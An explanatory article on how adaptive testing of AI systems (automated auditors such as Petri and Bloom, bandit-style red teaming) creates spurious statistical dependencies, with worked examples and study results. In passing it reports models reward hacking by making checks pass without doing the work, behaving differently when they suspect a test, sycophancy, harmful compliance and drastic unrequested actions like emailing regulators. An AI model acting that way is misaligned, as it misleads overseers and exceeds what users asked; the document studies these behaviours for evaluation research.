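# Spurious dependencies when the tester's choice of test depends on the tested system

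## What a test estimates when the tester reacts to the system

People test AI systems by giving them questions or tasks and scoring the results. In the simplest case, the tester fixes the questions beforehand and gives every system the same ones. In much current testing, however, the tester chooses each question based on what the system has just done, keeps only the questions that caused trouble, or spends months improving the system against one unchanging list. These practices are sensible and often hard to avoid, but each can produce a correlation in the results that comes from the tester's choices and would not appear in a test written without knowledge of the system's behaviour.

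Suppose a tester asks a chatbot ten questions, each on a different subject, and it gets only the medical one wrong. The tester then asks twenty more medical questions, sees two more wrong answers, and reports that medicine is the chatbot's weak point. The results seem to support this, with 3 failures in 21 medical questions and none in the 9 others.

Now suppose the chatbot gets one question in ten wrong in every subject. Ten questions then produce exactly one failure about 39% of the time. That failure is as likely to be in law or geography as in medicine, and twenty further questions in the same subject produce two more on average. The record is therefore roughly what one should expect from a system that is equally reliable in every subject, and the report would have named geography if the first failure had been there.

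If the tester drew the twenty follow-up questions fairly from across the field, two wrong out of twenty is still a reasonable estimate of the failure rate in medicine. But the tester did not ask twenty law questions for comparison, and counted as evidence the failure that led them to focus on medicine.

### Terms

| Term | Meaning | In the medical case |
|---|---|---|
| System | the model or product under test | the chatbot |
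| Item, x | one test: a question, prompt, task or conversational turn | one question |
| Content feature, C | a property of an item, such as topic, length, language or difficulty | the subject |
| Failure, Y | 1 if the system answers wrongly or shows the unwanted behaviour, otherwise 0 | a wrong answer |
| History, Hₜ | all items and outputs up to step t | the first ten questions and answers |
| Selection rule, π | the rule, explicit or not, that turns the history into the next item, a decision to stop, or a choice of what to report | "ask more about whatever just went wrong" |
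| Target quantity, θ | the number the tester wants to estimate | the gap in failure rate between medicine and other subjects |

A test is adaptive when its selection rule, which may be an unwritten hunch, uses the system's outputs. In symbols, the tester draws the next item xₜ₊₁ from π(· | Hₜ). *ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes its automated search for language models' failures this way. A spurious dependence is an association between content and outputs that appears in the test record but would disappear if the tester assigned items without regard to the system's behaviour.

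The failure rate that a test aims to estimate is defined only for a specified population of items, such as a set of questions for a chatbot. For a population P, the failure rate is θ = E[Y(X)], the average of Y over items X drawn from P. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often models produce runaway or endlessly repetitive answers, and the estimates varied substantially with the distribution of prompts as well as with the model.

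"The effect of content" also needs a careful definition. *Compared to What?* (2026) points out that even a one-word edit to a prompt, such as changing a patient's gender, changes vocabulary, grammar and word statistics as well as the attribute the experimenter meant to change. Medical questions likewise tend to differ from legal ones in more than their subject. The workable definition of the effect of medical content is therefore only the difference in failure rate between two stated pools of items, such as a bank of medical questions and a bank of legal ones.

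### Why fixed and random choices work

Each item in the medical pool can be treated as already having a result, 0 or 1, whether or not anyone ever asks it. (If the system's answers vary between attempts, each item has a probability of scoring 1 instead, and the argument is the same.) A tester who draws items at random gives each the same chance of entering the test, so the sample average matches the pool average apart from luck, which matters less as the sample grows. The same is true of the legal pool, so the difference between the two sample averages estimates the difference between the pool averages without systematic error.

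Medical researchers call groups formed in this way exchangeable. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026) explains that random allocation balances every other characteristic between the groups on average, including unmeasured ones. Researchers can therefore attribute the remaining difference to the treatment.

A list of questions fixed in advance gives a slightly weaker guarantee. Its author wrote it before seeing any outputs, so the system's behaviour cannot have influenced the choice of questions, which rules out spurious dependence as defined above. A comparison between subjects may still be unfair, since the author may have picked hard medical questions and easy legal ones.

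*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) includes this requirement in a general account of what conclusions a benchmark score can support. A benchmark is a standard set of items with a scoring rule. The account borrows from the theory of psychological testing, where a score supports a conclusion only together with stated conditions. The most modest conclusion is that a model's average error on the test items approximates its expected error on new items from the same source. This holds if the evaluation data are independent of the model, the items are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough items.

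Adaptive choice breaks the independence of data and model. When xₜ₊₁ is drawn from π(· | Hₜ), the item depends on the system's earlier outputs, and a different system would have received a different test. The items are also no longer independent of one another, because each depends on the results of earlier ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that their conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, and that the conclusion still holds under some forms of dependence, including adaptivity. However, the guaranteed margin of error can become much wider, so the tester needs more items for the same confidence.

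### Two ways to get a correlation without an effect

A common cause influences both which item the tester chooses and how the system answers it, so the two correlate although neither affects the other. Statisticians call this confounding. In an example from Bashir and colleagues, repeated studies find that people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. This happens because richer and better-educated people buy more books and see the dentist more often, not because buying a bookshelf improves gum health.

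The same thing happens in AI logs. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt et al., 2026) describes a service that sends harder queries to its larger model. A naive comparison of the logged results makes the larger model look worse because it got the harder queries. In an adaptive conversation, the conversation so far is often the common cause of the tester's next question and the system's next answer. A muddled answer leads the tester to press the point, and it also leaves the system with a muddled exchange to continue from.

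When someone selects on a common effect, keeping only the cases with a certain outcome, independent causes of that outcome become correlated among the cases that remain. This is usually called collider bias. *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19 disease risk and severity* (Griffith, Morris and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with a prestigious school that selects on academic and sporting ability. Suppose half of all applicants are strong academically, half are strong at sport, the two are unrelated, and the school takes anyone with at least one of these strengths. Of 100 applicants, it admits 75. Half of the 50 academically strong students are also good at sport, but all of the other 25 are, because the school rejects applicants with neither strength. Academic and sporting ability are therefore negatively correlated among the admitted students.

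Adjusting for a common cause removes a false association, while adjusting for a common effect, or restricting the data to it, creates one. A tester who controls for everything in the log may therefore create a false association. Griffith and colleagues also stress that collider bias does more harm than an ordinary unrepresentative sample. The association exists in the sample as a whole, but interpreting it as causal is wrong even for the individuals in that sample.

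### How the dependence gets in

One way a tester can react to the system is through the choice of the next item. The search program of Huang and colleagues has a "Micro" mode that works roughly as the medical tester did, generating close variants of an earlier question by swapping a name or an attribute. A "Macro" mode looks for new topics. The program steers its effort towards lines of questioning that have produced failures so far.

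The mix of modes differed between models. In searches seeded from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, 64% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's tests came from the local mode, compared with 37% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The recorded error rates were 68% and 38%. Some of that gap may well be a real difference between the models, but the models were given different tests, so the error rates alone don't show how much.

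Dependence can also arise after the questions have been asked, when the tester decides which items to keep or report based on the outputs. In Griffith and colleagues' simplified account of British COVID-19 testing in early 2020, health workers were tested regardless of symptoms and everyone else only when ill enough for hospital. Among the people tested, health workers therefore appear to have mild disease. Similarly, a safety team might log every medical conversation, because medicine is a priority, and log other conversations only when they contain a failure. If the system fails in 5% of conversations on every topic, the log will show a failure rate of 5% for medicine and 100% for everything else.

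Real collections are less extreme, but the share of failures in a filtered test set can still be far from any system's failure rate. Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-as-Search*, searched for errors made by three assistants that answer questions about meetings, and published 3,009 question-and-answer pairs from the search. Of these pairs, 1,047 (35%) are failures, but the assistants failed on only 5.2%, 10.1% and 15.3% of the questions during the search.

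A single tool can combine adaptive choice and selective reporting. In Petri, released in October 2025 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, an "auditor" model converses with the system under test and adjusts to what it does. A "judge" model then scores the transcripts and selects the most concerning ones for human readers. A reader who sees only those transcripts sees a sample shaped by both the auditor's adjustments and the judge's selection.

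The remaining way a system and a test can become dependent is through development, when a developer scores the system on a fixed set of items, changes it, scores it again and keeps the changes that helped. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers used for many years while adapting to each other's results. They treat this adaptation as a violation of independence between model and data. How much a reused test set misleads in practice is a separate, empirical question.

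Adaptive choice and selective reporting make the test depend on the system, while reuse makes the system depend on the test. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2018) makes similar distinctions in statistics. It studies experiments in which earlier results decide what data to collect next, and proves that under natural conditions the resulting averages are biased downward. It separates this from adaptive data analysis, where the data stay fixed and the analyst adapts, and from selective reporting, which geneticists call the winner's curse. The distinction matters when checking a result, because a complete log of the test run shows how the tester chose and dropped items but doesn't record the versions a developer tried and abandoned months before.

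### Why testers adapt anyway

The failures that matter most are often rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may behave safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. If one prompt in 100,000 triggers a failure, a random sample of 1,000 prompts contains 0.01 failures on average. For the same effort, Khairy and colleagues found failures on 7.1% of questions with adaptive search, which uses earlier results to choose later tests, compared with 2.9% with random probing.

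Items also cost money, particularly when each one is a long task or needs a human grader. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 papers on cheaper evaluation of language models and reports that on several widely used benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the items can give results close to those of the full set. Adaptive methods try to save more by picking the items most informative about the model being tested and stopping once the score is precise enough. The survey notes that different models then get different items, which complicates comparison, and that the chosen items may no longer represent the full benchmark.

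A fixed list of tests can cover only what its author anticipated. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they address and found only two aimed at entirely unforeseen behaviour. Exploratory tools such as Petri can help fill this gap. When Anthropic ran Petri, it saw models try to report wrongdoing by the fictional companies they worked for, sometimes even when the supposed wrongdoing was putting sugar in candy. A list written before anyone had seen such transcripts probably wouldn't have included that case. Adaptive testing of this kind is now routine. Anthropic has used Petri in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests for whether models would sabotage AI research.

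Adaptive testing is therefore good at finding failures, but without further work it is poor at estimating how common they are. *CART* (2026), which presents an adaptive system for red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), warns that the share of tests in each risk category shows how the search allocated its tests and does not estimate how common the risk is in the world. In one set of its experiments, a category that received fewer tests had the highest failure rate.

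Eshra and colleagues make the same complaint about automated red teaming in general, but their own method adapts to the system and still estimates the probability of failure. It starts from a random sample of prompts and keeps the fraction that produce the worst outputs. It then generates more prompts from the original distribution, restricted to those at least as bad as the ones it kept, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions gives the estimate. If each round keeps the worst tenth, and after two rounds 30 out of 100 prompts cross the failure threshold, the estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 in 1,000. Every round uses the system's outputs to select prompts, but the selection rule is explicit and the multiplication accounts for it. The estimate applies only to the starting distribution, which here is artificial and built from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues offer it for comparing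 models under common conditions, and caution against reading it as the failure rate that users would encounter.

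## When the next question follows from the last answer

The medical tester in the first example reacted to the chatbot once, by asking more about the subject of the first failure. In a conversation, the tester reacts at every turn, so the earlier turns can be a common cause of the next question and the next answer.

### Two topics with the same risk

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 two-turn conversations. Whatever the topic, the system has a 10% chance of failing at each turn in half of the conversations and a 50% chance in the other half. The tester cannot tell which kind of conversation it is and always starts with topic A. The tester then switches to topic B after a failure and stays on A after a pass.

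On the first turn, 50 of the 500 low-risk runs and 250 of the 500 high-risk runs fail. The tester therefore moves those 300 runs to topic B, where 83% of runs are high-risk, compared with 36% of the 700 runs that stay on topic A.

| Second turn | Low-risk runs | High-risk runs | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic B (first answer failed) | 50 | 250 | 5 + 125 = 130 | 0.13/0.30 = 43% |
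| Topic A (first answer passed) | 450 | 250 | 45 + 125 = 170 | 0.17/0.70 = 24% |

Topic B looks nearly twice as dangerous as topic A. More data would not correct this, because a million runs would give the same two percentages. A tester who started with B and switched to A after each failure would reach the opposite conclusion.

The two kinds of run could come from different systems recorded in the same log. Perhaps the developer updated the model halfway through the test, or the service sends some conversations to a smaller model. If so, the tester can find the error by recording the model version, because both topics fail at the same rate within each version, 10% in the low-risk runs and 50% in the high-risk runs.

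They could also be conversations with a single system, some of which have drifted. The drift may have started with a misunderstanding before the two scored turns, which the version number would not show, or with the first failure. A system that fails 30% of the time on the first turn, 43% of the time after its own failure and 24% after a pass would produce exactly the same table. The first failure would then be a cause of the second, but the topic would still be irrelevant.

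*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) describes a way to isolate this kind of drift. The method takes finished conversations in which a simulated user revealed a task piece by piece, and replays the user's messages unchanged while altering the assistant's side of the history, in one version a single answer at a time. Because the user no longer reacts, any change in the outcome comes from the assistant's earlier answers. The measured effect leaves out how the user would have responded to different answers.

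The tester's log contains one clue that something is wrong. Topic A failed 30% of the time on the first turn but only 24% on the second. If only the topic mattered, A would fail equally often on both. Something must carry over from one turn to the next, or the turn's position must matter, but the tester can't tell from this clue how much of B's 43% failure rate comes from the topic.

### Why adjusting for the first answer fails

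The usual way to control for a common cause is to compare cases in which it has the same value. Here that means splitting the runs by their first answer. But every run that failed the first question went on to topic B, and every run that passed it stayed on topic A, so neither group has follow-up questions on both topics.

The missing condition is overlap, which epidemiologists also call positivity. It requires that after every history, the tester had some chance of choosing each of the items under comparison. The standard formula for adjustment shows what goes wrong without it. To find how often the system would fail on B if the tester always asked about B on the second turn, one averages over the two possible first answers:

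failure rate on B = 0.30 × (rate on B after a failure) + 0.70 × (rate on B after a pass)

The first rate in brackets is 43%. The second could be anything from 0 to 100%, because the tester never asked about B after a pass, so the failure rate on B could be anything from 13% to 83%. The same calculation puts the rate on A between 17% and 47%. The true rate is 30% for both, but the data are equally compatible with B being 34 points safer than A or 66 points more dangerous.

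A regression cannot recover the missing information. Suppose the tester fits

second failure = a + b × (topic is B) + c × (first answer failed).

The two explanatory variables have the same value in every run, so the data determine only the sum b + c, which is 0.19. Setting b to 0.19 and c to 0 attributes the whole effect to the topic, but the reverse, which attributes it to the history, fits equally well. Statistical software typically drops one of the variables. If it drops the first answer, the output again shows the false topic effect.

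It would have helped if the tester had been less consistent. Suppose the tester had followed the habit only 80% of the time, for reasons unrelated to the system. After a failure, 240 runs would go to B and 60 would stay on A, and both groups would fail 43% of the time. After a pass, 140 would go to B and 560 would stay on A, and both would fail 24% of the time. The raw comparison would still be misleading, with failure rates of 36% for B and 26% for A, but comparing B with A separately after failures and after passes would correctly show no difference.

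This works even though the tester still doesn't know which runs are high-risk, because the kind of run affects the choice of topic only through the first answer, which is in the log. A tester can create the same variation deliberately by choosing the next item at random with known probabilities. But in practice, testers often react to more than a pass or a fail. If a tester changes the subject because an answer sounded evasive, the log's scores don't capture that reason, and adjusting for them would leave some of the confounding in place.

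### The same problem in medicine

Epidemiologists call this time-varying confounding. James Robins analysed it in a 1986 paper on deaths among workers in hazardous jobs. Workers whose health declines tend to leave, so the people with the longest exposure are disproportionately those who stayed healthy, and the hazard can look harmless.

Robins and colleagues later applied the analysis to early HIV treatment. Doctors were more likely to prescribe the drug zidovudine once a patient's count of CD4 immune cells had fallen, and patients with low counts were also more likely to die. Simply comparing treated and untreated patients therefore made the drug look worse than it was. In this example, the doctor is the tester, the cell count is the last answer, and the prescription is the next question.

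Adjusting for the cell count creates a second problem. The drug affects later counts, so holding them constant removes part of the drug's benefit from the estimate. Long conversations have the same structure whenever content matters. The second question affects the second answer, which influences both the third question and the third answer. The tester needs to adjust for the second answer when studying the third question because it is a common cause, but it is also a result of the second question. A single regression containing every previous answer can therefore mislead even when overlap holds. Robins's methods handle each decision in turn, using only the history before it, but they also require overlap.

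Designers of health apps can avoid the problem by running a micro-randomised trial, in which the app decides at random, often several times a day, whether to send a suggestion such as taking a walk. The probabilities may depend on what the user has been doing, but the researchers know them and keep them above zero for each option they want to compare.

### Models that write the next message

An automated auditor is a language model that acts as the tester. Petri, introduced above, has an auditor, a judge and a target, its name for the system under test. Meridian Labs now develops Petri with the UK's AI Security Institute, and the documentation, *Inspect Petri*, describes how an audit runs.

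A researcher writes a seed instruction, which can be a single paragraph about the scenario and the behaviour of interest. The auditor uses this to invent a user, draft the target's standing instructions and send messages for up to 30 turns by default. It also makes up the results of any tools the target tries to use, so it controls nearly everything the target receives. The judge then gives scores from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions, such as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user too readily.

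The selection rule π is now a language model, and nobody can write the rule down. A researcher reading the transcripts might notice that the target misbehaves more often after the auditor mentions a deadline. Deadlines may cause this, or the auditor may mention them mainly in conversations that are already going badly. If the auditor almost never mentions a deadline in a conversation that is going well, there is little overlap, and the researcher cannot tell from the transcripts which explanation is right.

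The auditor can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, which it often does when the target refuses or says it suspects a test. One audit can therefore contain several branches with different outcomes. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used a modified Petri to test whether four models would sabotage AI safety research. It reported results for the last branch, for any branch, and as an average over branches.

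The choice of which branches to count matters a good deal. Suppose a target mentions being tested in 30% of attempts, and the auditor rolls back once whenever this happens. If the attempts are independent, 30% of audits contain a mention in some branch, but only 9% have one in the last branch. Averaging over the branches within each audit gives 19.5%. In their own data, Souly and colleagues generally saw fewer mentions in the last branch, as expected.

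An auditor's instructions can also change the content of a test. Souly and colleagues told their auditor that its ultimate goal was to find misalignment. In scenarios meant as ordinary research, it sometimes rewrote a harmless task to make it alarming. For example, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about training models to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, and targets sometimes refused to help. Removing the instruction and related wording reduced refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but slightly increased them for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

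### The same target with different auditors

Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, measured how much Petri's results depend on what the auditor knows. They used two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, which gave them four auditor-target pairs. All the audits concerned coding agents, and they covered three behaviours:

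- harmful compliance, or following harmful instructions placed among ordinary tasks
- reward hacking, which here meant making a project's checks report success without doing the work
- sycophancy, or supporting a defective code change under pressure from the user

For each pair and behaviour, they planned 20 audits, or rollouts, in each of three conditions. The auditor received either no extra material, an open-source codebase to use as inspiration, or transcripts of the target's past behaviour on a related benchmark. With the transcripts, the auditor could plan its approach around what that target had done before. A panel of three other models scored the results from 1 to 10.

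Only reward hacking showed a consistent effect of the extra material. The average scores were as follows, with higher scores meaning more reward hacking.

| Auditor | Target | No extra material | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

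Slater and colleagues summarised the effects as odds ratios. The odds here are the probability that an audit scores above a given level divided by the probability that it doesn't. Across the four pairs, the codebase multiplied these odds by 0.28 (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.52), while the transcripts multiplied them by 24.7 (12.4 to 49.2). If half of the audits without extra material scored above some level, about 22% would do so with the codebase and about 96% with the transcripts.

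The codebase clearly reduced scores only when Grok was the auditor. With GPT-5.6 as the auditor, scores were already close to the minimum of 1, so they could not fall much further. The reason for the reduction is unclear. Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have limited the auditor's creativity, or that the targets may take fewer shortcuts in more realistic settings.

Adding the codebase had no consistent overall effect on sycophancy, but it moved some models' scores in opposite directions. When GPT-5.6 was the auditor, adding the codebase lowered DeepSeek's average from 5.7 to 4.1 and raised Grok's from 3.4 to 5.0. DeepSeek therefore appeared more sycophantic than Grok without the codebase and less sycophantic with it, although the gap between them with the codebase is small compared with the uncertainty.

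Slater and colleagues analyzed harmful compliance in only two of the four pairs. They left out the other two because safeguards blocked GPT-5.6 from acting as the auditor only when it had no codebase, so the missing results depended on the condition under study.

The large transcript effect seems to come mostly from the abstract of the benchmark's paper, which accompanied the transcripts, rather than from the auditors learning the targets' weaknesses. Slater and colleagues ran 20 more audits per pair with the abstract alone, and this recovered most of the increase. The transcripts seemed to add only a limited amount, mainly when Grok was the target.

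The abstract describes coding tasks that an agent cannot complete honestly because the tests contradict the specification. Such tasks are likely to provoke reward hacking in any target, which probably explains why past transcripts added so little. A second follow-up used scenario descriptions from another research team, and the transcript effect disappeared under the same judges. A codebase still reduced the scores in three of the four pairs.

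An audit score therefore applies to a particular auditor-target pair, under the stated instructions and materials. Without extra material, DeepSeek's reward hacking score was 1.7 with one auditor and 3.9 with the other. GPT-5.6 found no difference between the two targets, while Grok scored its own model higher. With only 20 audits per cell, some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the effect of the abstract is far too large to be explained that way. Slater and colleagues recommend trying several auditors before a main study.

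Their comparisons between conditions avoid the problem in the two-topic example because the researchers decided which material the auditor would receive before each audit, so the target's responses could not influence that decision. Analyses of individual messages within the conversations can still be confounded.

### Comparing models

When the same tester questions two systems from the same seed instructions, it follows the same selection rule but doesn't ask them the same questions. Suppose one system fails 10% of the time on topic A and another fails 30% of the time, while both fail 60% of the time on topic B. Each system's answers are unaffected by earlier turns, and the tester again moves from A to B only after a failure. On the second turn, the first system fails 15% of the time and the second 39%. This gap of 24 points is larger than the gap on either topic because the weaker system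 gets the hard topic more often. It correctly measures how the systems perform with this tester, but a reader could easily mistake it for how much they would differ on the same questions.

*Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) ran every target on 181 seed instructions with each of two auditors, and three judges scored the resulting 362 transcripts per target. Anthropic considers the scores meaningful mainly for comparing models. Their absolute size depends on how many of the seeds could plausibly provoke the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary. Using two auditors makes the comparison less dependent on the tendencies of either one, though a third might still produce a different ranking.

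Anthropic argues for adaptive audits mainly as a way to discover how models behave. It says that models can behave in more ways than people could test by hand, and that an auditor lets a researcher try a new idea with minutes of work. Individual cases of bad behaviour are also informative, regardless of the summary scores. A transcript of a target deceiving a user shows that the target can deceive users, however the auditor got there.

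Discovery can also lead to a controlled test. After Petri turned up models reporting wrongdoing by fictional employers, Anthropic varied one feature of the scenario at a time. The models' freedom to act, the complicity of the company's leaders and the seriousness of the wrongdoing all consistently affected how often the models reported it. Anthropic chose these features in advance, so the choice could not depend on the target's replies.

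The same company released a separate tool, Bloom, for measuring how common a known behaviour is. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) recommends Petri for exploration. Bloom generates many scenarios around one behaviour and runs them without rollbacks. A model still plays the user and reacts to the target's replies, and the choice of that model can change the scores substantially. In one test, the target had secret instructions to grow more enthusiastic during a conversation. It scored about 1 point higher than an ordinary target when GPT-5 ran the conversations, and about 6 points higher when other models ran them.

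Gupta and colleagues also checked whether rankings survive changes to the test. They ranked four Claude models by how much each favoured its own work when it was meant to be a neutral judge. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no overall agreement. It was 0.63 when they varied conversation length but only 0.38 when they varied how much reasoning the testing model did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still came out as the least biased in nearly every version, which is stronger evidence of a difference between the models than a gap in one version would be.

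Bloom can give every target the same single prompt to make the results exactly comparable. The target then can't influence the test, but the test no longer includes a conversation.

Testers can preserve part of a real conversation by replaying its opening to a new model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user message and had a new model write the next reply. When two models continue from the same opening, differences between their replies cannot come from different histories. OpenAI announced in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that it had started using the method before releases.

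The drawback is that the new model continues from another model's answers. To measure the resulting error, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue openings from GPT-5.2's conversations and, after GPT-5.4 was released, openings from its own. They estimated that the borrowed openings alone would have made their forecasts of misbehaviour rates wrong by at most a factor of about 2.5. Larger errors came from differences between the simulation and the real service. In the worst case, the forecast for one kind of misbehaviour was 21 times too low. The method also covers only one reply, so it may miss how users and models adapt to each other over several turns.

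A borrowed conversation history can change which model looks better. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026), a study of role-playing, used a good and a degraded version of the character's earlier turns while keeping the user's turns and the plot the same. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked above Gemini 2.5 Pro after the good history and below it after the degraded one. The history also affected the judge directly. The judge gave the same weak reply a lower score after the good history because the contrast was sharper.

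*TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that a good test of conversation needs users who react to the model, as real users do. Its simulated user follows written rules. One model summarises what the last answer did, a fixed set of priorities determines the user's response, and another model puts that response into words. Different answers with the same consequence for the task therefore get the same kind of response. Because the rules are written down, the selection rule is much easier to inspect than an auditor's. But a rule that always responds to a given situation in the same way provides no overlap, as in the two-topic example, so the resulting conversations cannot show what would have followed a different response.

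### Signs of being tested

If an auditor's message seems artificial, the target may also identify it as a possible evaluation and behave more cautiously, and that response then influences what the auditor does next. Souly and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases when it answered without a reasoning step, compared with 12.7% for the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5. A comparison of two such models may partly reflect how often each one identifies the test.

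Trying to make audits more realistic can change the comparison again, because the test may come to depend on the target in another way. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a second copy of the target criticise the auditor's planned messages and pick the most realistic version. GPT-5.5's criticism, for example, steered the auditor away from the intended scenario more than Claude Opus 4.8's did.

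Scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four targets and fell for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues attribute the difference to how the targets responded, since the audits had become subtler and more gradual for all four. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score came from drastic, unrequested steps, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits no longer created the situations that triggered them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests when they were part of routine work.

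## How sampling, stopping and reporting rules distort failure rates

In a conversation, earlier turns can affect later answers. A tester can prevent this by asking every question in a new session, but the failure rates can still be wrong if the results influence what the tester asks next, when they stop or which topic they report, as happened with the medical tester.

Statisticians study such decisions with a model called the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, with unknown average payouts, and decides after each pull which one to play next. In testing, each topic is an arm, each question is a pull, and a failure is the payout, because the tester is looking for failures.

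Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate three effects:

- **Sampling:** asking more about a topic after it produces failures biases its observed failure rate down.
- **Stopping:** ending the test sooner when failures appear biases the rate up.
- **Choosing:** reporting the topic with the highest observed failure rate biases the reported rate up.

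Each result holds when the other two decisions do not depend on the data. Bias here means the average observed failure rate over many repetitions of the whole test, minus the true rate. The observed rate in a single test can be above or below the true rate.

*CART* uses a bandit rule of this kind, called Thompson sampling, with 12 risk categories as its arms. For each category, the program draws a random number from the Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1) distribution, where f is the number of failures in the n tests run so far. This distribution describes the failure rates that are still plausible given those results. The program then tests the category with the highest draw. Categories with many failures tend to be chosen, but a barely tested category can also be chosen because its range of plausible failure rates is wide.

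Bandit rules can reward something other than failures. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) treats each prompt as an arm and rewards the prompts that most reduce uncertainty about the overall score.

### Asking more after a failure

Nie and colleagues give an example with three questions. The tester asks one question about topic A and one about topic B, then asks a third about whichever topic has the higher observed failure rate, or about A if the rates tie. Suppose the system fails 10% of the time on each topic.

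| First two answers | Probability | Third question | Average observed rate, A | Average observed rate, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 0.81 | A | 0.05 | 0 |
| A fails, B passes | 0.09 | A | 0.55 | 0 |
| A passes, B fails | 0.09 | B | 0 | 0.55 |
| Both fail | 0.01 | A | 0.55 | 1 |

The 0.05 is the average of a pass and a new question that fails 10% of the time, (0 + 0.1)/2. The 0.55 is the same calculation after a failure, (1 + 0.1)/2. Weighting each case by its probability gives

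A: 0.81 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.55 + 0.01 × 0.55 = 0.0955

B: 0.09 × 0.55 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0595

Topic A therefore shows an average failure rate of 9.55% and topic B 5.95%, only because of the tie rule. If ties went to B, the two rates would swap, and if the tester broke ties by flipping a coin, both topics would average 7.75%.

Both rates are too low because the tester follows up failures and passes differently. A failure on B usually leads to a second question on B, which the system will probably pass, cutting the observed failure rate from 100% to 50%. A pass on B never leads to a second question, so the observed rate stays at zero. The rate for topic A is less distorted because A gets a second question in 91% of runs, mostly regardless of the first result.

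Shin and colleagues give a formula for the bias of any topic picked in advance:

bias = −Cov(observed rate, number of samples) / E[number of samples]

The covariance, Cov, is positive if runs with more questions on the topic tend to have higher observed failure rates. E[number of samples] is the average number of questions on the topic. Because of the minus sign, asking more questions when the rate looks high lowers the average observed rate.

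The formula follows from counting failures in two ways. If every new question fails with probability p, whatever led the tester to ask it, the average number of failures is p × E[number of samples]. The number of failures in a run is also the observed rate times the number of samples, so its average is the product of their averages plus their covariance. Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives the formula. In the example, topic B gets 1.09 questions on average and the covariance is 0.0441, so the bias is −0.0441/1.09, or −4.05 percentage points.

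In 1,000 repetitions, the tester would ask about 1,090 questions on topic B and see about 109 failures, which is the correct 10%. Averaging the failure rates of individual runs introduces the bias, because a run with one question counts as much as a run with two. Adding up the counts across runs before calculating the rate avoids this, but it requires more than one run.

Nie and colleagues prove that the bias is never upward, for any number of topics, if the selection rule meets two conditions. First, a higher observed rate must never make a topic less likely to be chosen next, other things being equal. Second, when the tester does not choose a topic, that topic's results must not affect which of the other topics is chosen. Many standard bandit rules meet both conditions.

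### The hot stove effect

Researchers who study human learning call the same mechanism the hot stove effect. People avoid things that went badly the first time, so they never find out whether they were just unlucky. Those who were lucky come back, and further experience corrects their impression. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, notes that researchers have used this effect to explain why people underestimate how trustworthy others are. The effect can also make negative product reviews persist, since they deter customers who might have written more positive ones.

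If a system passes the first few questions on a topic, a tester looking for failures moves on, much as a person avoids something after a bad first experience. A risky topic on which the system passed by chance then stays on record as safe.

Denrell shows that the effect doesn't require complete avoidance. In one example, a learner makes two observations from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then makes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. The expected final average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners end up below zero. Collecting more data after low results instead biases the average upward, so a tester who retests topics that pass but not those that fail will tend to overestimate failure rates.

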